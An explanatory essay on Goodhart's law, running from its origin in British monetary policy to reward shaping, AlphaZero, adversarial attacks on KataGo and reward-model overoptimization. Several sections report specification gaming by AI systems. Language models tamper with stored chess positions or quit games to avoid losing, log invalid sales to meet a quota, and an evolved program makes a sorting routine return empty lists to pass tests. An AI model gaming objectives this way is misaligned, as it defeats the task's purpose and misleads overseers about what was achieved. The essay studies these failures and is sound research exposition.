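# Goodhart's law and goals with no winning condition: from games to research mathematics

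## Goodhart's law, and tasks with and without a winning condition

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want it to track once they make it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England in the 1970s, and it began as a joke about the money supply. University administrators, hospital managers and AI researchers have since taken it up because they all want things they cannot score directly, so they score something else and try to improve that score.

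The *goal* of a task is what the people who set it want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that they use in place of the goal when they train, select or evaluate. A *winning condition* is a rule, known in advance, for deciding when someone has succeeded at the task.

Chess has a winning condition. The rules define checkmate exactly, as a position in which the opposing king is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. Even two players who dislike each other can agree on whether the final position is checkmate, and a short computer program can check it. The result doesn't depend on how beautifully the winner played. A player can also win by resignation or on time, and the rules define those cases just as clearly.

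The task "be a better mathematician than the best living one" has no set judge, criterion or finishing point. The judges might be a prize committee, specialists in one field, or mathematicians fifty years from now. They might have to compare one candidate who proved a famous conjecture, another who built a theory that made a hundred lesser problems easy, and a third who trained half the people working in the subject. Success might take one great theorem or a whole career.

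Anyone can close these gaps by stipulating a winning condition. "Prove this conjecture by the end of next year" is one, or very nearly one. But most colleagues could still consider someone who meets it a lesser mathematician than someone who doesn't, because the stipulation has replaced the goal with a proxy. A task is *open-ended* if no winning condition captures everything that people want from it. AI developers give their systems both kinds of task, and they need a score for training and testing in either case.

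### From the money supply to university audit

In the early 1970s, many central banks began to use the quantity of money in the economy as a guide for controlling inflation. Money can be counted in several ways. A narrow count, M1, leaves out most savings, while a broad one, called £M3 in Britain, includes deposits that earn interest. The approach depended on a stable link between the chosen count and people's incomes, and Goodhart's job was to find out whether Britain had one. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the estimates the Bank of England published in 1970 looked quite stable for both counts. The Bank used them as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971.

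Broad money then grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of its publication, though the one for M1 kept working. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the change of rules. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such good rates on deposits that some well-placed borrowers could arguably take out a loan, deposit the money in a bank and make a profit. Each such loan added to £M3 without anyone buying anything.

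Goodhart noticed a pattern across countries that went beyond ordinary forecasting failure. Between 1972 and 1974 these equations failed in most of the developed world, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the country's central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. The oil shock and the property boom could explain why such relationships broke down in general, but they do not so easily explain why the chosen one broke down most.

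Goodhart presented the observation at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which hosted the conference, lists two papers by him in the published proceedings. The line appears in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a central banking blog, Goodhart describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He contrasts his law with the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy no longer hold. Goodhart thinks his law covers this and a little more, because the authorities also respond to the target. Once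 they have announced a target, they have a motive to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures.

The best-known version of the law is shorter and comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), who wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, is about the spread of audit through British universities, and her example was the upper second-class degree. As it becomes the expected result, it distinguishes less between students. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, note that Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Hoskin (1996) pointed out that the wording implies measures go bad only when they become targets.

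Strathern's statement is stronger than Goodhart's because it applies to any measure and omits his qualification that a regularity will *tend* to collapse. Taken literally, it is too strong, as a little arithmetic will show.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither sentence explains why the link between measure and goal breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, so the regulator keeps every state of the world in which M is above some threshold and discards the rest.

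Noise in a measure is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. If a school gives its mathematics prize to the pupil with the top mark in a single exam, the winner is probably good at mathematics and was probably also lucky on the day, because choosing the highest mark selects for both ability and luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four types because it affects every inexact measure.

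In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves the system into a range of conditions where the old relationship does not hold. Suppose an insurer predicts storm damage using a wind gauge that reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The predictions work on ordinary days but fail in the severe storms that matter. Sometimes the insurer's model is at fault instead of the gauge. A straight line may fit the data from ordinary days well but be badly wrong in stronger winds, where the true relationship curves.

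In the remaining two mechanisms, somebody acts on the system as well as selecting from it. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, results on two different tests usually go together, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills the whole class in test technique, that common factor disappears, and a score on one test becomes a poorer guide to the score on the other. This can happen even if the teacher has misunderstood nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the class need not be worse off, though more drilling may achieve less than moderate drilling did.

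*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Social scientists have a related idea called Campbell's law, after the psychologist Donald Campbell: the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

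An adversary can exploit a proxy without offering a bounty. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model in which the regulator's proxy is the goal plus an error, M = G + X, while another party ranks the options by its own goal multiplied by that same error. For example, a city council scores tenders, X is the polish of the document, and the contractor cares about profit. The contractor submits tenders for which profit times polish is high. Among these tenders, polish goes with profit, even though the two may be unrelated across all possible tenders. Since high scores also go with polish, the council serves the contractor's aim when it correctly applies its own rule and picks high scores.

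The mechanisms often occur together, as they seem to have done with the British money supply. Lifting the lending limits changed how banks behaved (causal), and borrowers with their own aims then inflated the count (adversarial). Regression probably contributed too, because central banks tended to choose the count with the most stable past record, and a count chosen that way tends to do less well afterwards. But regression alone would only have made the chosen count ordinary, so it can't explain why that count became the worst.

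### Where a maximum lies, and what a thousand candidates show

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the extremal case mathematically in a comment on Google+. He observed that the location of a function's maximum can be very unstable. Two functions may agree closely on typical inputs but peak in entirely different places because they disagree at a few edge cases.

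For example, suppose 999 of 1,000 designs have true values between 0 and 10, and the other has a true value of −100. A proxy scores the 999 correctly but scores the bad one at +100. Its average error is only 0.2 per design. An inspector who checks ten designs at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a program that picks the highest-scoring design will always pick the bad one.

Keeping the proxy close to the goal on every input would protect against this. If the two never differ by more than ε, the design with the highest proxy score falls short of the best possible design by at most 2ε, because the proxy can overrate the chosen design by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. Tests on typical inputs give no such guarantee. They measure the average disagreement, but maximising the proxy favours designs where the disagreement is largest.

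Goodhart's law does less harm when there is no rogue design at the edge. Suppose each of 1,000 candidates has a goal value G and a measurement error E, both drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The proxy is M = G + E, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart with specific numbers. We then select the candidate with the highest M.

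The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. M has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41 and the best proxy score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. G and E contribute equally to the spread of M, so on average half of any given score is goal and half is error. The winner's expected goal value is therefore about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if we could select on G directly.

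Selecting on the proxy delivered about 70% of the value that a perfect measure would have, whereas a candidate picked at random has an expected value of 0. Strathern's sentence is therefore too strong as it stands. However, the score overstates the winner's value by a factor of two. The proxy is also less informative among the finalists, since its correlation with the goal falls from 0.71 in the whole pool to about 0.3 among the top one per cent.

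Selecting from more candidates widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value, but the true value still rises. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. A noisier measure widens the gap more. If the error has three times the spread, the best of 1,000 scores about 10.2 and has a true value of about 1.0.

This example cannot show harm. A winner who scores 4.6 has less than a one in a thousand chance of being worse than the average candidate, and nothing in the set-up makes a high score damage the goal. Changing the shape of the error does not introduce harm either. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay, keeps the model of goal plus independent error and finds that the result depends on how common very large errors are. If they are rare, as under the bell curve, one can select as hard as one likes, but if they are common enough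 to give the error "heavy tails", hard selection ends up choosing little except error. According to the discussion under the essay, "catastrophic" here means losing the gain and returning to where one started, not doing damage.

Optimising a measure does damage only when there is a trade-off. *Constructing Goodhart*, another online essay, suggests that trade-offs usually arise because a working factory has already made the improvements that help on some count and hurt on none, since everybody agrees to those at once. The remaining changes raise one quantity but lower another, so pushing one measure higher reduces something that nobody is measuring. Hood and Piotrowska retell the classic illustration, a perhaps apocryphal cartoon from the Soviet magazine *Krokodil*, in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by producing one enormous nail. The factory neither faked its output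 nor broke a rule, but it used up steel that might have made useful nails. Researchers use the term *over-optimisation* for pushing a proxy past the point where further gains still help the goal, and they have since traced that point in experiments with learned proxies.

### Three problems that go by one name

People cite Goodhart's law for at least three different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

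Sometimes the goal is clear but hard to measure. A doctor testing a heart drug wants patients to be alive in ten years, but that takes ten years to observe, so the doctor looks at blood pressure in the meantime. The thousand candidates are another example, because each had a definite G hidden by noise. Better or more frequent measurement helps in such cases. If the selector averages four independent readings of each candidate instead of taking one, the winner's expected value rises from 2.3 to 2.9, out of a possible 3.2.

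The nail factory had a different problem. The planners could presumably recognize a useful nail, but they had left usefulness out of the target, so weighing the nails more accurately would not have helped. Something similar happened when the British government set a target to improve access to family doctors, and some practices stopped letting patients book three or more working days ahead. Patients could tell at once that nobody had intended this, although nobody had thought to rule it out.

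*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimisation in general-purpose AI, argues that nobody can in practice translate all of a developer's intent into a formal objective, so some misspecification is inevitable. It also argues that without a mathematical description of the gap, a developer cannot tell whether it is harmless or will lead to failure under strong optimisation. The first claim is plausible for any goal as broad as "what people prefer", but it does not establish how large the gap is, and one gap in the arithmetic above loses less than a third of the possible gain. The second claim is more troubling because, as Tao's remark shows, a proxy may look faultless on every case that anyone has checked. Where people can recognise what they want without being able to define it, the natural remedy is to show them results and ask, but their approval then becomes the proxy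 and has its own weaknesses.

The hardest cases are those in which the people who hold the goal have not settled what it is. There is then no hidden G for a measure to approximate, and no settled intention to state more precisely. Two mathematicians who agree about every line of a proof may still disagree about whether the subject needed it. Hood and Piotrowska observe something similar about gaming: whether a manoeuvre with the figures counts as gaming or as a legitimate workaround depends on whom one asks. Whoever sets a target in such a case is using a bad measure and also taking a side in the dispute, possibly without noticing that there is one.

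The goal "Be a better mathematician than the best living one" involves all of these problems. A long proof is either correct or not, but checking it takes a lot of work. Mathematicians often feel able to judge whether a proof explains anything and seldom try to define what that means, though Tao tried in a 2026 essay to define what problem solving is for. They also disagree about how much weight to give explanation relative to the number of theorems proved, and a faster way of checking proofs would not resolve that disagreement.

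## Games: scoring points against winning

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI was training programs to play video games, including a motorboat race called CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used these points as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself towards those that bring more reward.

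OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners whose boat ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players. The comparison is a little unfair because the human players were presumably racing. However, OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, and anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the program raced better than people.

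OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Points also come early and often, which helps a program learn. An untrained program presses the controls more or less at random, so its boat will almost never finish the race, but it will hit a target now and then. If only finishing earned a reward, nearly every attempt would score zero and give the program nothing to learn from. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) lists this among the general difficulties of specifying a task: even a simple objective is hard to learn if reaching it takes a long time or many decisions in a row.

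*Reward shaping* means giving rewards on the way to the final outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the boat to show that these extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose a course takes two minutes to complete and has 40 targets worth a point each. A boat that circles, hitting three targets every six seconds, earns 60 points in that time. A weaker learning algorithm might never have found the lagoon and might have finished the race, so a better algorithm can make a flaw in the reward more harmful.

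A known way to shape rewards without this risk is to give the boat points for every metre it gains along the course and take away the same number for every metre it loses. A lap of the lagoon then earns nothing, because the boat ends where it began. In the simplest form of this method, the designer picks a function Φ that measures how promising each position is, and rewards a move from position s to position s′ with Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole route, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is Φ(end) − Φ(start), so detours and circles earn no extra points. Krakovna and colleagues mention such "potential-based" rewards as the exception to their warning. The method is easy to apply to a race track, where the direction of the finish is obvious.

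### Training on the result alone

Another solution is to reward only the result. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. Earlier chess programs such as Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, judged positions by features that people had designed and weighted, including the value of the remaining pieces, king safety and pawn structure. These features are proxies for a winning position, and they can mislead, since a player who is a queen ahead may be about to be checkmated. AlphaZero started with the rules and no such features (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

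AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate v of the game's outcome. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The program plays a full game against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, using the network's probabilities and estimates to decide which ones to examine.
2. When the game is over, the rules give it a score z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
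3. The training procedure goes back through positions from the game and adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z. It also raises the probability of the moves that the search favoured.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The third step reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. Here p represents the network's move probabilities and π represents those the search produced.

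Like the points in CoastRunners, the estimate v gives the program feedback at every move, but the program isn't rewarded for a high v. If the network overrates positions in which it has an extra queen, it will enter such positions and lose some of the games, and those losses will correct its estimate downwards. No result could correct the value of a target in the lagoon, because the points were the final measure of success. The chess program can raise its average z only by winning more or losing less, so capturing a queen helps only as far as it improves the result. The values of z also match tournament scoring, which gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, in placing a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss.

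Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero could learn from such sparse feedback partly because it always had an opponent of its own strength. Two beginners who play each other still produce winners and losers, whereas a lone boat steered at random doesn't finish the race. Chess games also take little computation to simulate, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate them.

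### Wins that nobody intended

Rewarding wins instead of points removes the conflict between the two, but people usually want a win for some further reason. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class on AI at the University of Texas at Austin, and for the final project his students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, in which each generation is made from the better-scoring networks of the one before. Its move encoding allowed very large coordinates, so it could play on a square enormously far away. Many of the other programs then enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Networks that made such a move straight away therefore won a lot of games.

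The story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers. Lehman, Clune and colleagues chose it and 31 others from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", so the collection is not evidence of how common such results are.

A program that crashes ought to forfeit, and on an infinite board a distant square is arguably a fair place to play. The tournament's winning condition worked as written. But the class was presumably meant to teach students to build programs that play well, and winning was a proxy for that. The same collection describes an evolved program that had to repair a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked whether the routine's output was in order. The program made the routine return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Researchers eventually got working repairs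 in such cases by rewriting the tests or forbidding particular tricks, though they had to see each trick before they could rule it out.

Language models have since produced similar results without anyone training them on the game. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, set several models to play chess against Stockfish. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often tampered with the stored state of the game. Both are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a smaller test with ordinary tic-tac-toe and an opponent that played perfectly, so honest play could achieve a draw at best. The most common trick was again to alter the stored position. When told not to lose, models frequently avoided a loss by quitting the game.

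*Lessons from a Chimp* criticises research on deceptive behaviour in AI. It argues that many of these studies report that models sometimes misbehave but don't state a hypothesis or include a proper control, and that they describe the behaviour as intentional when a more ordinary explanation would do. For example, a model told to beat an opponent it can't beat may simply have received a confusing instruction.

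In 2026 Goodhart Labs ran a chess evaluation in which a model could reach a chess engine from its workspace, and counted any request to the engine during the game as cheating. The lab told the model in the prompt that the test was meant to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms. *CheatBench* (2026) repeated the test, then changed only that sentence, so that the stated purpose was to measure chess ability "with other players". Engine use fell sharply in both models tested and stopped altogether in one of them, Anthropic's Fable.

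Much of what the original test counted as cheating therefore depended on its wording. This reading seems fair to the models, since a person told to beat the world's best chess algorithm might also wonder whether an engine was allowed. But the rewording did not eliminate the behaviour in the second model, and consulting an engine is milder than rewriting the board, so the experiment doesn't settle how to read Palisade's result.

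There is also evidence of *specification gaming* (meeting the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose) outside games. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regard the earlier chess and tic-tac-toe tests as single toy settings, and they built eight settings of their own. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid sales to meet its quota. The researchers counted it as specification gaming if the model reached the quota by logging invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings.

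They also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming was not confined to chess, and its rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Some of that rise may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting it give up, reduced the gaming substantially but did not end it.

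### Beating a superhuman Go program

Programs that play Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups, raise a different problem. The rules are clear and the programs win without any tampering, but people can draw the wrong conclusions from those wins.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Like AlphaZero, it trains by playing itself, and with enough search it is far stronger than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its parameters.

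The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go. Under those rules, KataGo got no credit for territory that still had stray enemy stones in it. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, so the same board could be a win for KataGo under human scoring and a loss under Tromp-Taylor. KataGo had trained and was playing under the Tromp-Taylor rules, so it lost by its own winning condition.

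Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which found a weakness that doesn't depend on scoring. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

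This attacker is bad enough at Go that human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. The rating systems used in chess and Go give each player a single number, and no set of single numbers can describe a circle like that. The attacker's rating would depend on which opponents were counted, since it would be the best player in history based on its games against KataGo and worse than amateurs based on its games against them.

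A person can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

The claim that KataGo plays Go better than people is therefore true if it means that KataGo beats people who play normal Go, however good they are, but false if it means that no person can beat it. A win rate is an average over the opponents a player has faced, and in training KataGo played almost entirely against itself. Its reward correctly measured whether it won each game, but training used wins against copies of itself as a proxy for wins against any opponent.

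### How the defences fared

People can quickly learn to avoid the trap, but extra training did not fully protect KataGo from it. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the trap was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training against the improved KataGo it won 47% of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different design, a *vision transformer*, in case the old design was the cause.

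| Defence | KataGo-style defender's search per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from trap positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from trap positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

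The first of these attackers found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. The others all used some version of the ring. These versions look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to handle, but a defender trained against one was still vulnerable to the next.

The defences held well against the attacks they had trained on, and they generally increased the computing power needed for new attacks. The separate attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Even so, training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Since the new network design failed as well, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, which may never lead a program to explore the positions where it is weak.

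They conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks, because Go is a favourable case, with a narrow choice of moves and hugely superhuman programs. That seems right where somebody is looking for weaknesses, or where training rewards a program for finding flaws in whatever scores it. It is less clear for a mathematician working on a conjecture, since nobody is choosing the problem to exploit the mathematician's blind spots.

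### Rules, an opponent and an end

The rules of chess don't change while a program learns the game. AlphaZero could learn from a vast number of games because a few lines of code could score each one, and tests made of small games, such as the 2026 benchmark ARC-AGI-3, are attractive for the same reason. Part of mathematics is similar, since the rules for a valid proof step can be fixed and a computer can apply them. But no rule determines which theorems are worth proving, and mathematicians revise their opinions about that as the subject develops.

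Games also have an opponent, who makes the task harder as the player improves. Research has rivals and referees, but none of them automatically supplies the next problem at the right level of difficulty. Someone has to choose it, and choosing good problems is a large part of what people admire in a mathematician. An opponent also exposes mistakes. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years without noticing its blind spot, until a team built a player to look for it and knew it had succeeded because KataGo lost.

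A game ends, and its result can then be credited to every move that led to it, but mathematics has no such endpoint. A theory that looks like a dead end may prove useful forty years later, so anyone who scores it today has to choose a cutoff date. The safe kind of reward shaping doesn't help much, because it needs someone who can say how far each position is from the finish.

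## Reward models: what happens as a learned proxy is optimised harder

There is no rule for deciding whether an answer to a question about tax or grief is helpful, but people who see two answers can usually say which one they prefer. AI developers collect these preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers by predicting human judgements. They then select high-scoring answers or train a model to produce them. The score is a proxy for human approval, and researchers can optimise it harder step by step and see what happens to that approval.

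### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model by adding an output that returns a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Labellers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training assumes that they prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, and it adjusts the network until the labellers' actual choices come out as likely as possible. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of 1 should win 73% of comparisons and a lead of 3 should win 95%. Only differences count, so researchers can put the zero wherever they like, often at the average score of the language model before any optimisation.

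The simplest way to use the score is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This is the same procedure as picking the top scorer from a thousand noisy candidates. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, making the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

To say how much optimisation has taken place, researchers measure how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the starting model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the optimised model gives it with probability P(x), then

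KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all answers and the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model at first answers a question "yes" or "no" equally often. If it says "yes" 60% of the time after training, the KL divergence is 0.02, and if it always says "yes" it is 0.69. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.19 for two answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000.

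In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a *KL penalty* from the score that training maximises. The penalty is the KL divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient β. The reward model was trained on answers like those of the starting model, so its scores are probably most reliable for answers of that kind.

### The 2022 experiment with a gold model

Asking people to judge the results at every stage would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model that OpenAI had previously trained on human preferences. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the researchers defined its scores as correct. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers used most of these labels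 to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

As the optimisation went on, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
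- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy, and the gold score peaked sooner with smaller proxies than with larger ones. To illustrate, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1 in the first formula. The gold score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls back to 1.6 at d = 8. At d = 10 it is zero, the same as before any optimisation. In practice, best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach d = 5, whereas the longest run in the experiment used 60,000 answers and reached about 3.2.

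The second curve falls more slowly after its peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4, about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. For best-of-n sampling, the curve returns to zero at twice the value of d at its peak. The second curve's formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for small d.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers and only then tried 60,000. The formula predicted the longer run well, which is stronger evidence for it than a close fit to results they already had.

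Noise alone can't explain the fall, because with independent bell-curve noise, as with the thousand candidates, the expected gold score would rise whenever the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues think such noise mostly lowers a, while b mainly reflects answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

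Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much fresh data helped, but passing over the same data four times did not. The larger of the two language models tested gained less, since it started from a better position. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy any faster, at least at these sizes.

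The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but the gold score at that distance was no better than without the penalty. Developers could have had the same result by stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

They expected more from collecting new labels as training proceeds. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance, and a and b stay the same throughout, the gold score under their formula for reinforcement learning rises by b·d·log k. In the example above, four rounds would bring the gold score at d = 7.4 to about 5.1 instead of zero. These assumptions are generous, and the experiment did not test the result.

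The design leaves out cases where human labellers misjudge whether an outcome is what they want, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. In an earlier project, a robotic hand trained on human judgements learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A reward model that predicted those judgements perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

### A larger test in 2026

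The language models in that experiment belonged to the GPT-3 family and were small by current standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

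The peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons, M, roughly in line with √(log M). Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds 0.72 to √(log M), and another hundredfold increase would add only 0.60. This formula fit far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy it was hardly distinguishable from log M, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

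Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit of this form. They assume that the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that nobody chose the pairs for comparison with knowledge of those values or of the prompts to come. Then no method that stays within a KL divergence of K can raise the average true value by more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

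where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. The second term is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so the best one can hope for is the best relevant answer among those 2M. A developer who lets K grow well beyond log(pM) therefore gains nothing from the extra distance.

This limit is only a ceiling, so it doesn't imply that the true value falls. The experiment likewise concerns the height of the peak, not how steeply the true value drops after it. The researchers approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to the high-scoring answers in a fixed sample, rather than training a language model. The study supports the older finding that optimising against a reward model helps only up to a point, and it links that point to the data used to train the reward model. It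 also cites 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, who found the same rise and fall when they trained language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for simulated worlds with finitely many states and actions. It describes each *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Expected reward is linear on this solid, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which policies improve. The proxy and the goal are two such directions, with an angle between them.

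A warehouse robot illustrates the idea in two dimensions. Let x be its speed and y its care, both measured from where it starts. Suppose people value x + y, but the proxy counts only x. At first the robot can speed up without becoming less careful, so training takes it from (0, 0) to (2, 0). There it reaches a constraint, along which each further unit of speed reduces care by two units. Training moves the robot along the constraint to (3, −2), where care can't go any lower. The proxy rises from 0 to 2 to 3, but the true value rises from 0 to 2 and then falls to 1.

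The same thing can happen in higher dimensions. If the angle is less than 90° and training starts in the interior, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the true reward must rise at first. When training meets a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the new direction can lower the true reward. Later turns are more dangerous because the proxy improves less per unit of distance after each one.

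This suggests a stopping rule. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. For the robot, θ is 45° and sin θ is about 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the first stretch and about 0.45 on the second, where it gains one unit over a distance of √5. The rule therefore stops the robot at (2, 0), the best point on its path.

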